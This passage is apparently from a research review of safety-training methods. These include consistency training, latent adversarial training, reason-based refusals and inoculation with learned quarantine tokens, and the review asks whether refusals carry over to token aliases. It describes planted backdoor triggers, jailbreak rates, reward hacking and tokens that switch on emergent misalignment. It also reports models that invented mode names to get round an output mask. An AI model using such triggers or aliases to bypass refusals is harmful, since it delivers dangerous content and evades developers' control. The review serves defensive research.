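Training on one input changed the response to another that never appeared in the training data, which is encouraging for aliases. But all of these inputs were triggers, so the experiments do not show that a plain instruction and its alias are linked in the same way.

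### Consistency training on outputs and activations

Consistency training makes a model respond in the same way to two versions of a prompt, usually a plain request *x* and a version *x′* with misleading text added. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compare two forms. In the output form, the model first answers the plain prompt, then learns to give the same answer *y* to the altered one:

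$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x'), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)$$

The activation form ignores the answer and compares the residual stream *h* at each layer *l* and token position *t*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{activation}} = \mathbb{E}_{l,t}\left[\big\|h_{\theta,l,t}(x') - h_{\theta_0,l,t}(x)\big\|^2\right]$$

Here θ₀ is the model before training. The average covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share, because training on every position was unstable.

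The table gives results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained separate versions for harmful requests and for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistakes.

| Training | Disguised harmful requests answered | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered | Wrong suggestions resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 98.1% | 86.0% |
| Output consistency | 2.9% | 73.1% | 89.2% |
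| Activation consistency | 52.2% | 95.2% | 86.7% |

Output consistency training had by far the larger effect on harmful requests, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless ones. It does not necessarily bring the two prompts' activations closer together. In the smaller Gemma 3 4B, they moved further apart during this training.

The activation form works on the residual stream, where an alias and its instruction might have similar representations. It usually trains the model to process a prompt as if the added text were absent. This doesn't suit aliases, because an alias carries the request itself. A model that learned to ignore the alias would neither obey the request nor refuse it. Researchers could instead pair each alias with its plain instruction in training, but only for aliases they already know.

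Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) provide the clearest evidence that models can learn this kind of consistency superficially, in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained a Gemma and a Llama model to disregard cues such as "I believe the answer is B" in multiple-choice questions. They tested the two forms above, a third that matches attention patterns, and a fourth that uses reinforcement learning. Training reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones, whereas ideally the models would have resisted wrong suggestions and still benefited from correct ones.

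The position of the cue also mattered. In training, it always came before the question. On new questions with the cue in the same place, every method removed at least 80 percent of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions. With the cue after the answer options, the activation and attention methods removed only 14 to 28 percent. Moving a suggestion does not change its meaning, so the models had partly learned to discount text based on its position. Training the output method on cues in several positions made it work on cues after the answer options too, but in Llama it halved the method's effect on cues before the question.

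Gupta and colleagues then looked at a small set of attention heads that carry cues to the answer. Resetting these heads to their activations without the cue corrected 60 to 91 percent of the errors that remained after training, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12 percent. The training had weakened the cue's effect, but the model still used the same mechanism.

Results were more encouraging for a learned trigger. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) started with models fine-tuned on bad advice about extreme sports, under a system prompt that described the bad behaviour. The models gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to general questions 29 to 40 percent of the time with this prompt, and almost never without it. The researchers then trained the models to give the same answers with the prompt as they gave without it. One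 pass over at most 200 examples brought the rate with the prompt close to zero.

The effect extended to paraphrases of the prompt and to hints at the same behaviour, with at most 3 percent of the answers misaligned. Extra training on ordinary instructions closed only part of the gap, so the consistency examples helped. This is good evidence of transfer across wordings, but every wording was in plain language, so a learned alias would be a harder test.

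Consistency training also copies whatever the model does by default, including its faults. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven methods to models fine-tuned to misbehave. The activation form reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, by 55 percentage points on average, but it increased sycophancy by 19 points. They attribute the increase to the models already being sycophantic on the plain prompts that supplied the training targets. Pairing an alias with its instruction can therefore, at best, make the alias as safe as the instruction already is.

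### Training against disturbed activations

Latent adversarial training does not require anyone to know the trigger or alias. It searches for changes to a model's activations that produce an unwanted response, then trains the model to respond well despite them. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, treat the network as early layers *f* followed by later layers *g*. For a prompt *x* with a wanted response *y* and an unwanted response *ỹ*, they solve two problems in turn:

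$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\, \tilde y\big), \qquad \min_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta^{*}),\, y\big)$$

The loss is low when the model is likely to give the stated response. The first step finds the disturbance δ, of size at most ε, that makes the unwanted response most likely. The second step adjusts the weights so that the model gives the wanted response despite this disturbance. In practice, the researchers disturbed the residual stream at several layers, but only at the prompt's tokens.

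They added this procedure to direct preference optimisation to remove planted triggers. It greatly improved removal, although the training used neither the triggers nor an exact description of the behaviour. They present it as a possible solution to the *Sleeper Agents* problem. Ordinary answers were somewhat worse than with preference optimisation alone. For one trigger, the average quality score on prompts without it was 2.64 before training, 3.56 after preference optimisation alone and 3.08 with the disturbances added.

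The same approach made refusals more robust. After ordinary refusal training, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers up to 14.3 percent of the time, depending on how the request was presented. When Sheshadri and colleagues also disturbed the embeddings and activations during training, the highest rate was 6.8 percent. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.9 to 61.3 percent.

Of these methods, this one comes closest to training on aliases in advance. Disturbing the embeddings exposes the model to unusual input vectors, as a soft prompt does. Disturbing later activations could also cover aliases stored in the weights, whatever their surface form. But the search covers only disturbances up to size ε, and Hewitt and colleagues found that trained embeddings can become unusually long, so an alias might produce activations outside that range. The method also needs examples of the unwanted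 response, so it suppresses a known behaviour rather than teaching the model to recognise a request in any form.

Disturbing activations is not always better than disturbing embeddings. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) describes an earlier version of the method that did not target a particular unwanted response. The researchers planted eight keyword triggers, each tied to a nonsense text, and tried to remove them using two datasets. Disturbing activations worked better with one dataset, and disturbing embeddings with the other.

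Representation rerouting, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024 as "circuit breakers", also acts inside the network. As Irpan and colleagues describe it, the method fine-tunes a model to divert the activations that harmful content produces, so that the model can't use them. In principle, it would stop an alias that produces the same activations as a harmful request. But the examples of harmful and harmless text chosen for training determine which activations it diverts. It could therefore miss an alias that sends its own signal through the middle layers, as the Latin phrases in Gaperon may do.

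### Training on reasons instead of fixed refusals

Another way to make refusal depend less on wording is to change the answers in the safety examples. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, divide a typical refusal into a standard sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They used ordinary fine-tuning to train four base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, keeping the harmful requests the same but changing the form of the answers. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that contain risky words, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?"

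| Answers in the safety examples | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence only | 3%, 2% | 48%, 44% |
| Refusal sentence, then reason | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% |
| Varied refusal sentences, then reason | 2%, 2% | 55%, 55% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 2%, 4% | 44%, 46% |
| Reason only | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 4%, 5% | 80%, 72% |

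Leaving out the refusal sentence greatly reduced mistaken refusals but slightly increased harmful answers on one test set. The polite opening did nearly as much damage as the refusal sentence, although it doesn't express a refusal. Any repeated opening therefore seems to make the model more likely to react to superficial features of the request.

To test this directly, Kim and Kim trained five more versions of the model, each with a different chosen word. They added the refusal sentence only to answers about requests that contained that version's word. This affected about 51 of the 256 safety examples, and the rest gave only reasons. They then tested each version on 50 harmless questions for each word. The last column averages the results for the four versions trained with a word other than the one being tested.

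| Word in the harmless question | Answered: reasons only | Answered: refusals added for this word | Answered: refusals added for another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 83% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 82.5% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 65.5% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88.5% |

In every row, the model answered fewer questions when the refusal sentence had accompanied that word in training. The drop averages about 11 percentage points compared with the last column. The most dramatic-looking result, for "money", is mostly unrelated to the word itself, since the model answered only 42 percent of those questions when the refusals accompanied other words. Against that column, the drops for "kill" and "money" are about three questions each. Together, the five results are still good causal evidence that a standard refusal can become attached to a word.

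A model that has learned to refuse when it sees particular words would probably not refuse a harmful request made through an alias, which need not contain any of them. Training on reasons alone may not fix this. On four collections of harmful requests, many of them disguised, Llama gave harmful answers 20 percent of the time after training on reasons alone and 21 percent after training on both refusal sentences and reasons. Removing the refusal sentences stopped many refusals of harmless requests, but it hardly improved the model's ability to recognise harm in unfamiliar wording.

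### Fixed refusals as a special case

Standard refusals also seem easy to overwrite. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated sentence, or a natural response specific to each request. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 steps and also gave them in reply to new harmful requests. It apparently learned the refusal as it would any other string to produce when a request is harmful.

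The gradients for the model's output weights supported this. Their size was 58.6 for the fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed string and 7.3 for natural responses, so the natural responses required much less change to the model. The comparison used only four requests and did not separate the effects of length, variety and relevance.

The researchers then continued training on 10,000 harmless instructions. The table shows how often three models gave harmful answers before and after this further training.

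| Model | Fixed refusals: before | Fixed refusals: after | Natural responses: before | Natural responses: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% | 74.8% | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% | 86.5% | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35.1% | 60.6% |

Models trained on natural responses ended up safer than those trained on fixed refusals in all three cases, but they still gave harmful answers to most harmful requests. Some of this advantage existed from the start. In Qwen, harmful answers rose by 30 points with natural responses and by 26 with fixed refusals. Llama was the only model in which the rise was clearly smaller with natural responses.

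These experiments concern what the model learns to produce and do not identify the internal signal that triggers a refusal. They matter for aliases mainly because someone may create an alias by fine-tuning the weights after safety training. That fine-tuning may weaken refusals in general, so the model could obey the alias for reasons unrelated to its wording.

### A direct test with a harmless instruction

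None of these studies measures whether a refusal taught in plain words carries over to an alias. The islands test proposed earlier could do so. Researchers would first create the token and confirm that it produces answers about islands as reliably as a written request does. They would then freeze its embedding and train the model to decline written requests about islands, leaving the token out of that training. The order matters because a token trained in a model that already declines these requests could learn to get around the refusal.

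If *r* is the share of requests the model declines, transfer is the rise for the alias divided by the rise for the plain wording:

$$T = \frac{r_{\text{alias}}^{\text{after}} - r_{\text{alias}}^{\text{before}}}{r_{\text{plain}}^{\text{after}} - r_{\text{plain}}^{\text{before}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the refusal carried over completely, and 0 means that it did not carry over at all. Dividing by the rise for plain requests allows for refusal training that works imperfectly even on those. The numbers in this table are invented:

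| Request | Declined before | Declined after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islands, in plain words | 2% | 92% | 90 points |
| Islands, through the alias | 3% | 48% | 45 points |
| Payments, in plain words | 2% | 2% | 0 points |
| Payments, through an alias | 3% | 21% | 18 points |

Transfer appears to be 45/90, or 0.50. But the model also declines more requests that use the payments alias, although it was never taught to decline that topic. Some of the rise for the islands alias probably reflects a general reluctance to answer prompts with strange tokens. Subtracting the 18-point rise for the payments alias leaves 27/90, or 0.30. This control is necessary because Bouger and colleagues found that the effects of training spread between triggers with unrelated meanings.

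A low value is informative only if the token still stands for islands after the refusal training. In the invented example, researchers would need to check that the model still answers about islands in the 52 percent of alias requests it does not decline.

Researchers could compare transfer for the alias with transfer for paraphrases and translations of the island requests. A score of 0.30 for the alias would be unremarkable if translations scored 0.35, but would suggest a problem specific to aliases if translations scored 0.95. Researchers could then repeat the test with each training method. If safety examples in more varied wording raised transfer for paraphrases but not for the alias, the method would have covered more wordings without making refusal depend on meaning.

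Training several tokens for islands from different starting points would also help, because very different vectors can produce the same behaviour. Researchers could compare each token's activations with those of the written request, layer by layer. If the model refused mainly the tokens whose activations resembled the written request's in certain middle layers, researchers could patch those activations into runs with the other tokens to see whether the resemblance causes the refusal.

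## Can a learned token be used to contain unwanted behaviour?

Training data often teaches a model useful and harmful behaviour together, and developers can't always separate the two. If training ties the harmful behaviour to a learned token that nobody uses afterwards, the model might show only the useful behaviour.

In the main study of this idea, a token weakened unwanted behaviour outside its context, but overall it worked no better than a prompt in plain English. Related words also brought much of the behaviour back. A later method worked better on some tasks by training the token differently and deleting its embedding before release.

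### Asking for the behaviour during training

The idea builds on inoculation prompting, which Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) introduced in separate papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. Developers train the model on examples with a prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave that request out when they use the model. For example, to keep a coding model from learning to cheat on tests, Wichers and colleagues tell it during training to hard-code the solution.

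Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model picked up both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals. They also used the method against emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. Training with a prompt that described the assistant as malicious greatly reduced this for three datasets.

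Their explanation is that the prompt makes the training answers less surprising, which leaves less pressure to change the model in general. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of *p*, the loss is −log *p*, and gradient descent pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − *p*. For example, if the model gave the first Spanish word a probability of 0.02 without the prompt and 0.60 with it, the prompt would cut the push towards Spanish from 0.98 to 0.40, while the capitals would stay as surprising as before. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) supports this explanation by citing Wichers and colleagues, who found that prompts which elicit the behaviour more strongly also inoculate better.

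### Why a meaningless tag does not inoculate

On this account, a meaningless tag should fail because it does not make the behaviour more predictable. Tan and colleagues compared four prompts for training on insecure code. A general description of malice and a specific description of faulty code both worked. An arbitrary string failed, as did a prompt that closely resembled the specific description but left out the faults.

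A new token also starts out meaningless, so developers would have to teach the model its meaning before using it. Another experiment by Tan and colleagues suggests that a learned alias can inoculate, but not reliably. They first trained a small Qwen model to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on answers in capitalised Spanish under one of these prompts. "Bob" suppressed Spanish about as well as an explicit request for Spanish did, while "Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals.

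A fixed prompt can also affect training even if it doesn't explain the behaviour being trained. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, a 2026 blog post, reports that models can tie whatever they learn to an arbitrary prompt that is present throughout training. Removing the prompt then weakens useful behaviours as well as unwanted ones. Varying the prompt's wording across training examples reduces this effect.

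### Defining a quarantine token before fine-tuning

The main study is by O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They gave a new token, the quarantine token, its meaning during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and learning to chat. They used the base version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, with 120 billion parameters, and proceeded in four steps:

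1. They trained the model on 300 million tokens of invented documents about the quarantine token, mixed with as much text from its original pretraining. The documents portray AI systems that behave harmfully in a mode marked by the token and normally outside it.
2. They taught the model to chat with 200,000 ordinary conversations, none of which mentions the token.
3. They fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations containing risky medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. A system prompt, in one of 64 wordings, placed the model in the token's mode.
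4. They tested it under the prompt "You are an AI assistant", without the token.

The in-distribution test used 280 new questions asking for the same kinds of advice. Six out-of-distribution tests measured other misbehaviour, such as harmful goals or compliance with forbidden requests. The researchers also repeated the fine-tuning with the answers rewritten in German, capitals, Shakespearean English or verse, to see whether harmless habits remained.

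The most informative control received the same system prompts during fine-tuning but had not been trained on the defining documents. Its tokenizer also split the token's name into ordinary tokens. Averaged over the original and rewritten answers, the control's misalignment rate was 0.49 in distribution and 0.41 out of distribution. For the model whose documents combined risky advice, misuse and AI systems acting against people's wishes, the rates were 0.21 and 0.17. The wording of the system prompts therefore can't explain the lower rates.

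However, the control, unlike the main model, lacks both the documents and the single new token. Three other models help to separate the effects of these two differences. Their documents tied the token to baking, to the Golden Gate Bridge, or to no change in behaviour. Misalignment still fell by an average of 9 points in distribution and 13 points out of distribution, compared with 32 and 20 points for documents about unsafe behaviour. The documents' content mattered a great deal for risky advice, but about two-thirds of the out-of-distribution reduction occurred without any mention of unsafe behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this may partly be because models learn to tie behaviour to whatever is present in training.

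The harmless styles did carry over to prompts without the token, so the model had not ignored everything it learned under the token. German and Shakespearean English transferred about as well as with inoculation prompting, but capitals and verse transferred less well.

The model had not lost the bad behaviour either. With the token back in the system prompt, misalignment rose to about the control's level, while the styles became only slightly more common. The same happened in the models with harmless documents, so the risky-advice fine-tuning probably tied the behaviour to the token, regardless of the documents' content.

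### Where the method fell short

Plain inoculation prompting did at least as well overall. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned another model on the same advice, using 64 paraphrases of an English prompt that asked for harmful advice. This model gave risky advice less often than any of the midtrained models, had a similar rate of other misbehaviour, and kept the harmless styles better. Its training also needed no special documents.

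The token's best result came in reinforcement learning. When only harmful advice was rewarded, the model with the combined documents stayed near zero misalignment without the token in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. But a model given a new set of documents of the same size did far worse in this test, so the success may have been partly luck.

The researchers also rewarded models for both giving harmful advice and following formatting instructions. In this setup, inoculation prompting worked better than the token. The midtrained models kept their new skill at following instructions, but they misbehaved more when a test question included formatting instructions, so the format had become a cue for misbehaviour.

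The result did not replicate well at other model sizes either. The method worked inconsistently in a 30-billion-parameter model. In a 550-billion-parameter model, it substantially reduced out-of-distribution misalignment but hardly changed in-distribution misalignment, and documents about harmless topics worked about as well as those about unsafe ones. The researchers tuned their settings only for the 120-billion-parameter model, so other settings might have worked better. Even so, a developer could not rely on the method without retuning it for each model.

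Training on more documents did not reliably reduce misalignment. In a series of models trained on 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens of documents, misalignment was lowest at 300 million (0.26 in distribution and 0.19 out of distribution) and higher at 1.8 billion (0.38 and 0.26). O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models trained on the larger collections learned the misbehaviour itself more strongly than its restriction to the token, but they did not test this.

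### What brings the behaviour back

The most serious failure is that the behaviour returns without the token. O'Brien and colleagues tested the combined model with three prompts of the form "You are an AI assistant in … mode". The last two columns of the table show how much of the original improvement each prompt undoes, where 100 percent means a full return to the control's rates of 0.49 and 0.41.

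| Mode named in the prompt | In distribution | Out of distribution | Undone, in distribution | Undone, out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0% | 0% |
| Sandbox | 0.38 | 0.27 | 61% | 42% |
| Simulation | 0.43 | 0.33 | 79% | 67% |
| Quarantine | 0.51 | 0.37 | 107% | 83% |

Before the risky-advice fine-tuning, all four prompts gave rates of 0.00 and 0.02. The words alone do not make the model misbehave, so the fine-tuning must have attached the behaviour to them, even though they never appeared in the training system prompts.

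The model seems to have tied the behaviour to similar contexts as well as to the token. Both meaning and form could explain this. The three words resemble the token in meaning, since the documents present its mode as a controlled setting for research, and the sentence has nearly the same form as some of the training prompts. The differences between the words suggest that meaning plays a part, but measuring the effect of form alone would require a prompt such as "You are an AI assistant in standard mode".

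The effect of "quarantine" is surprising because the researchers kept the English word out of the documents, and the model received the token as a single unit, without its spelling. The connection between the token and the word probably came from the documents' description of the mode, unless the token's starting embedding already contained a trace of the word.

The models also handled the token poorly when it was used as a word in a sentence. After reinforcement learning, the researchers told three of the models that they were *not* in the token's mode, and all three still misbehaved to some extent. The token worked as an instruction, but its presence affected the models more than the meaning of the sentence containing it.

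English inoculation prompts also fail to fully contain unwanted behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When another model had written the answers, GPT-4.1 later gave misaligned replies to unrelated questions about 22 percent of the time under this prompt. Prompts with a similar form but a harmless or opposite meaning could also trigger such replies. When GPT-4.1 had written the answers itself, the rate with the original prompt was about 12 percent, and the other prompts had no effect. Training on a model's own answers may therefore narrow the range of prompts that trigger misaligned replies, though it did not help one of the other models they tested.

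The strongest evidence for a neighbourhood inside the model comes from Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*. They inoculated two Qwen models with English prompts, then measured how strongly various other prompts restored the behaviour. For each prompt *t*, they also calculated

$$a_t = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\cos\big(h(q,t),\, \mu\big)\big]$$

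where *h*(*q*, *t*) is the activation just before the model answers question *q* under that prompt, and μ is the average activation over the inoculated training examples. For emergent misalignment, the rank correlation between this similarity and the strength of the effect was 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. Similarity between the texts of the prompts gave 0.67 and 0.51.

When the inoculated behaviour was writing in capitals, the correlations for activations were 0.90 and 0.92, while those for text were slightly negative. The text correlations may be low because a prompt that forbids capitals looks much like one that asks for them. Kwon and colleagues point out that their results are correlations. Patching activations from one prompt into another could show whether the similarity causes the behaviour to return. They also did not test a learned token, so their result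 only makes the same explanation plausible for the quarantine token.

These leaks matter outside the laboratory because, according to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic used inoculation prompting in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

### A token that users cannot type

Africa and Holmes try to prevent anything a user can type from triggering the unwanted behaviour. They first train a new token's embedding on a frozen model, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the behaviour. They then fine-tune the model on a dataset in which half the examples are harmful and have the token as their entire system prompt, and the other half are good answers under other prompts. Before release, they delete the token's embedding.

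They compared this with stratified inoculation prompting, a method from *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) that also mixes in good answers but uses an English prompt. When given the English prompt, Qwen fine-tuned on bad sports advice gave misaligned answers 32 percent of the time with the stratified method and 0.1 percent with the deleted token. Across the informative comparisons on three models, the rate was 12 to 32 percent with the stratified method and at most 8 percent with the deleted token. Without such a prompt, models trained with the two methods gave about the same amount of bad advice.

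The method failed for sycophancy and harassment. The researchers wanted the model OLMo to keep the harmless habit of adding historical background to answers, but the method partly suppressed it.

Deleting a new token contains unwanted behaviour better if the token has been trained. In the sports and finance tests, typed English requests for bad advice rarely produced misaligned answers with either kind of token (1.8 percent of the time with a trained token and 2.0 percent with an untrained one). But the untrained token was a copy of the embedding for "thing", and in Qwen and Gemma typing that word restored the behaviour almost as strongly as the token did. With the trained token, none of 21 kinds of typed prompt made the sports or finance advice noticeably more dangerous than the base model's, although automated searches recovered part of the behaviour in two of the three models.

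O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model with the quarantine token in every system prompt of the risky-advice stage, so Africa and Holmes can't be right that the token did less well because its training lacked this step. A likelier reason is that O'Brien and colleagues wrapped the token in English sentences, which a user can type. When Africa and Holmes did something similar, typing the sentence with a look-alike in place of the token gave a danger score of 0.71 out of 1 if the token was untrained and 0.12 if it was trained. The risky-advice stage also included no good answers without the token, so it did less to teach the model to limit the behaviour to prompts with the token. The two studies used different models and tests, so neither explanation is certain.

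### Holding the switch

A token gives developers more control than an English sentence does. O'Brien and colleagues argue that developers can mask the token at inference by setting its probability to zero whenever the model writes. The model then can't put itself into the mode where it has learned to misbehave. They also left the token out of the midtraining loss, so that the model learned to react to it but not to write it. Leaving it out of the loss made the model considerably safer than an otherwise identical one, but they could not explain why.

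Masking the token in a model's output gives limited protection. During reinforcement learning, models that could not write the token invented names for the mode, such as "elcome mode", and some called themselves "quarantined". The token was already in their system prompt, so this does not show that a model can enter the mode unaided. But putting "quarantine" in a system prompt was enough to bring the behaviour back, so a model that writes the word might trigger the behaviour in itself. Masking the output also does not filter what users type.

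Deleting the embedding closes the direct route to the behaviour but leaves the behaviour in the model, and it returned when Africa and Holmes put the embedding back. Anyone who obtained both the model and the embedding could turn on the bad behaviour, including kinds that the training data didn't contain. The model of O'Brien and colleagues scored low on a personality test's scales for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy without the quarantine token in the prompt, but near the maximum on all three with it. Someone who can change a model's weights can often remove its safeguards anyway, so the added risk is greatest where only the developer holds the weights and an insider or a software error could insert the token.

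That risk may be acceptable when someone has a legitimate use for the behaviour the token unlocks. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains a model to use hazardous knowledge only when its reply begins with a marker. The developer's software puts the marker there, and a user who pastes it into a request gets a refusal. The paper acknowledges that bypassing this arrangement would be dangerous.

A trigger for unwanted behaviour could be safer if it required two parts. In a small pilot with a single training run, *Don't Inoculate Everything* tied an unwanted trait to an English prompt combined with a reserved token. The trait scored 74.4 with both, at most 17.3 without the token, and 20.0 when the token accompanied an ordinary assistant prompt.

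If nobody needs the behaviour, deleting it is safer than hiding it. A method called gradient routing sends what the model learns from flagged harmful examples into separate parameters, which developers then remove. In the main tests by Africa and Holmes, the model showed less unwanted behaviour with gradient routing than with their token in 11 of 12 cases. But gradient routing can also remove harmless behaviour. After training on the sports advice, Gemma kept the historical background in 13 percent of its answers with gradient routing, compared with 89 percent with the token.
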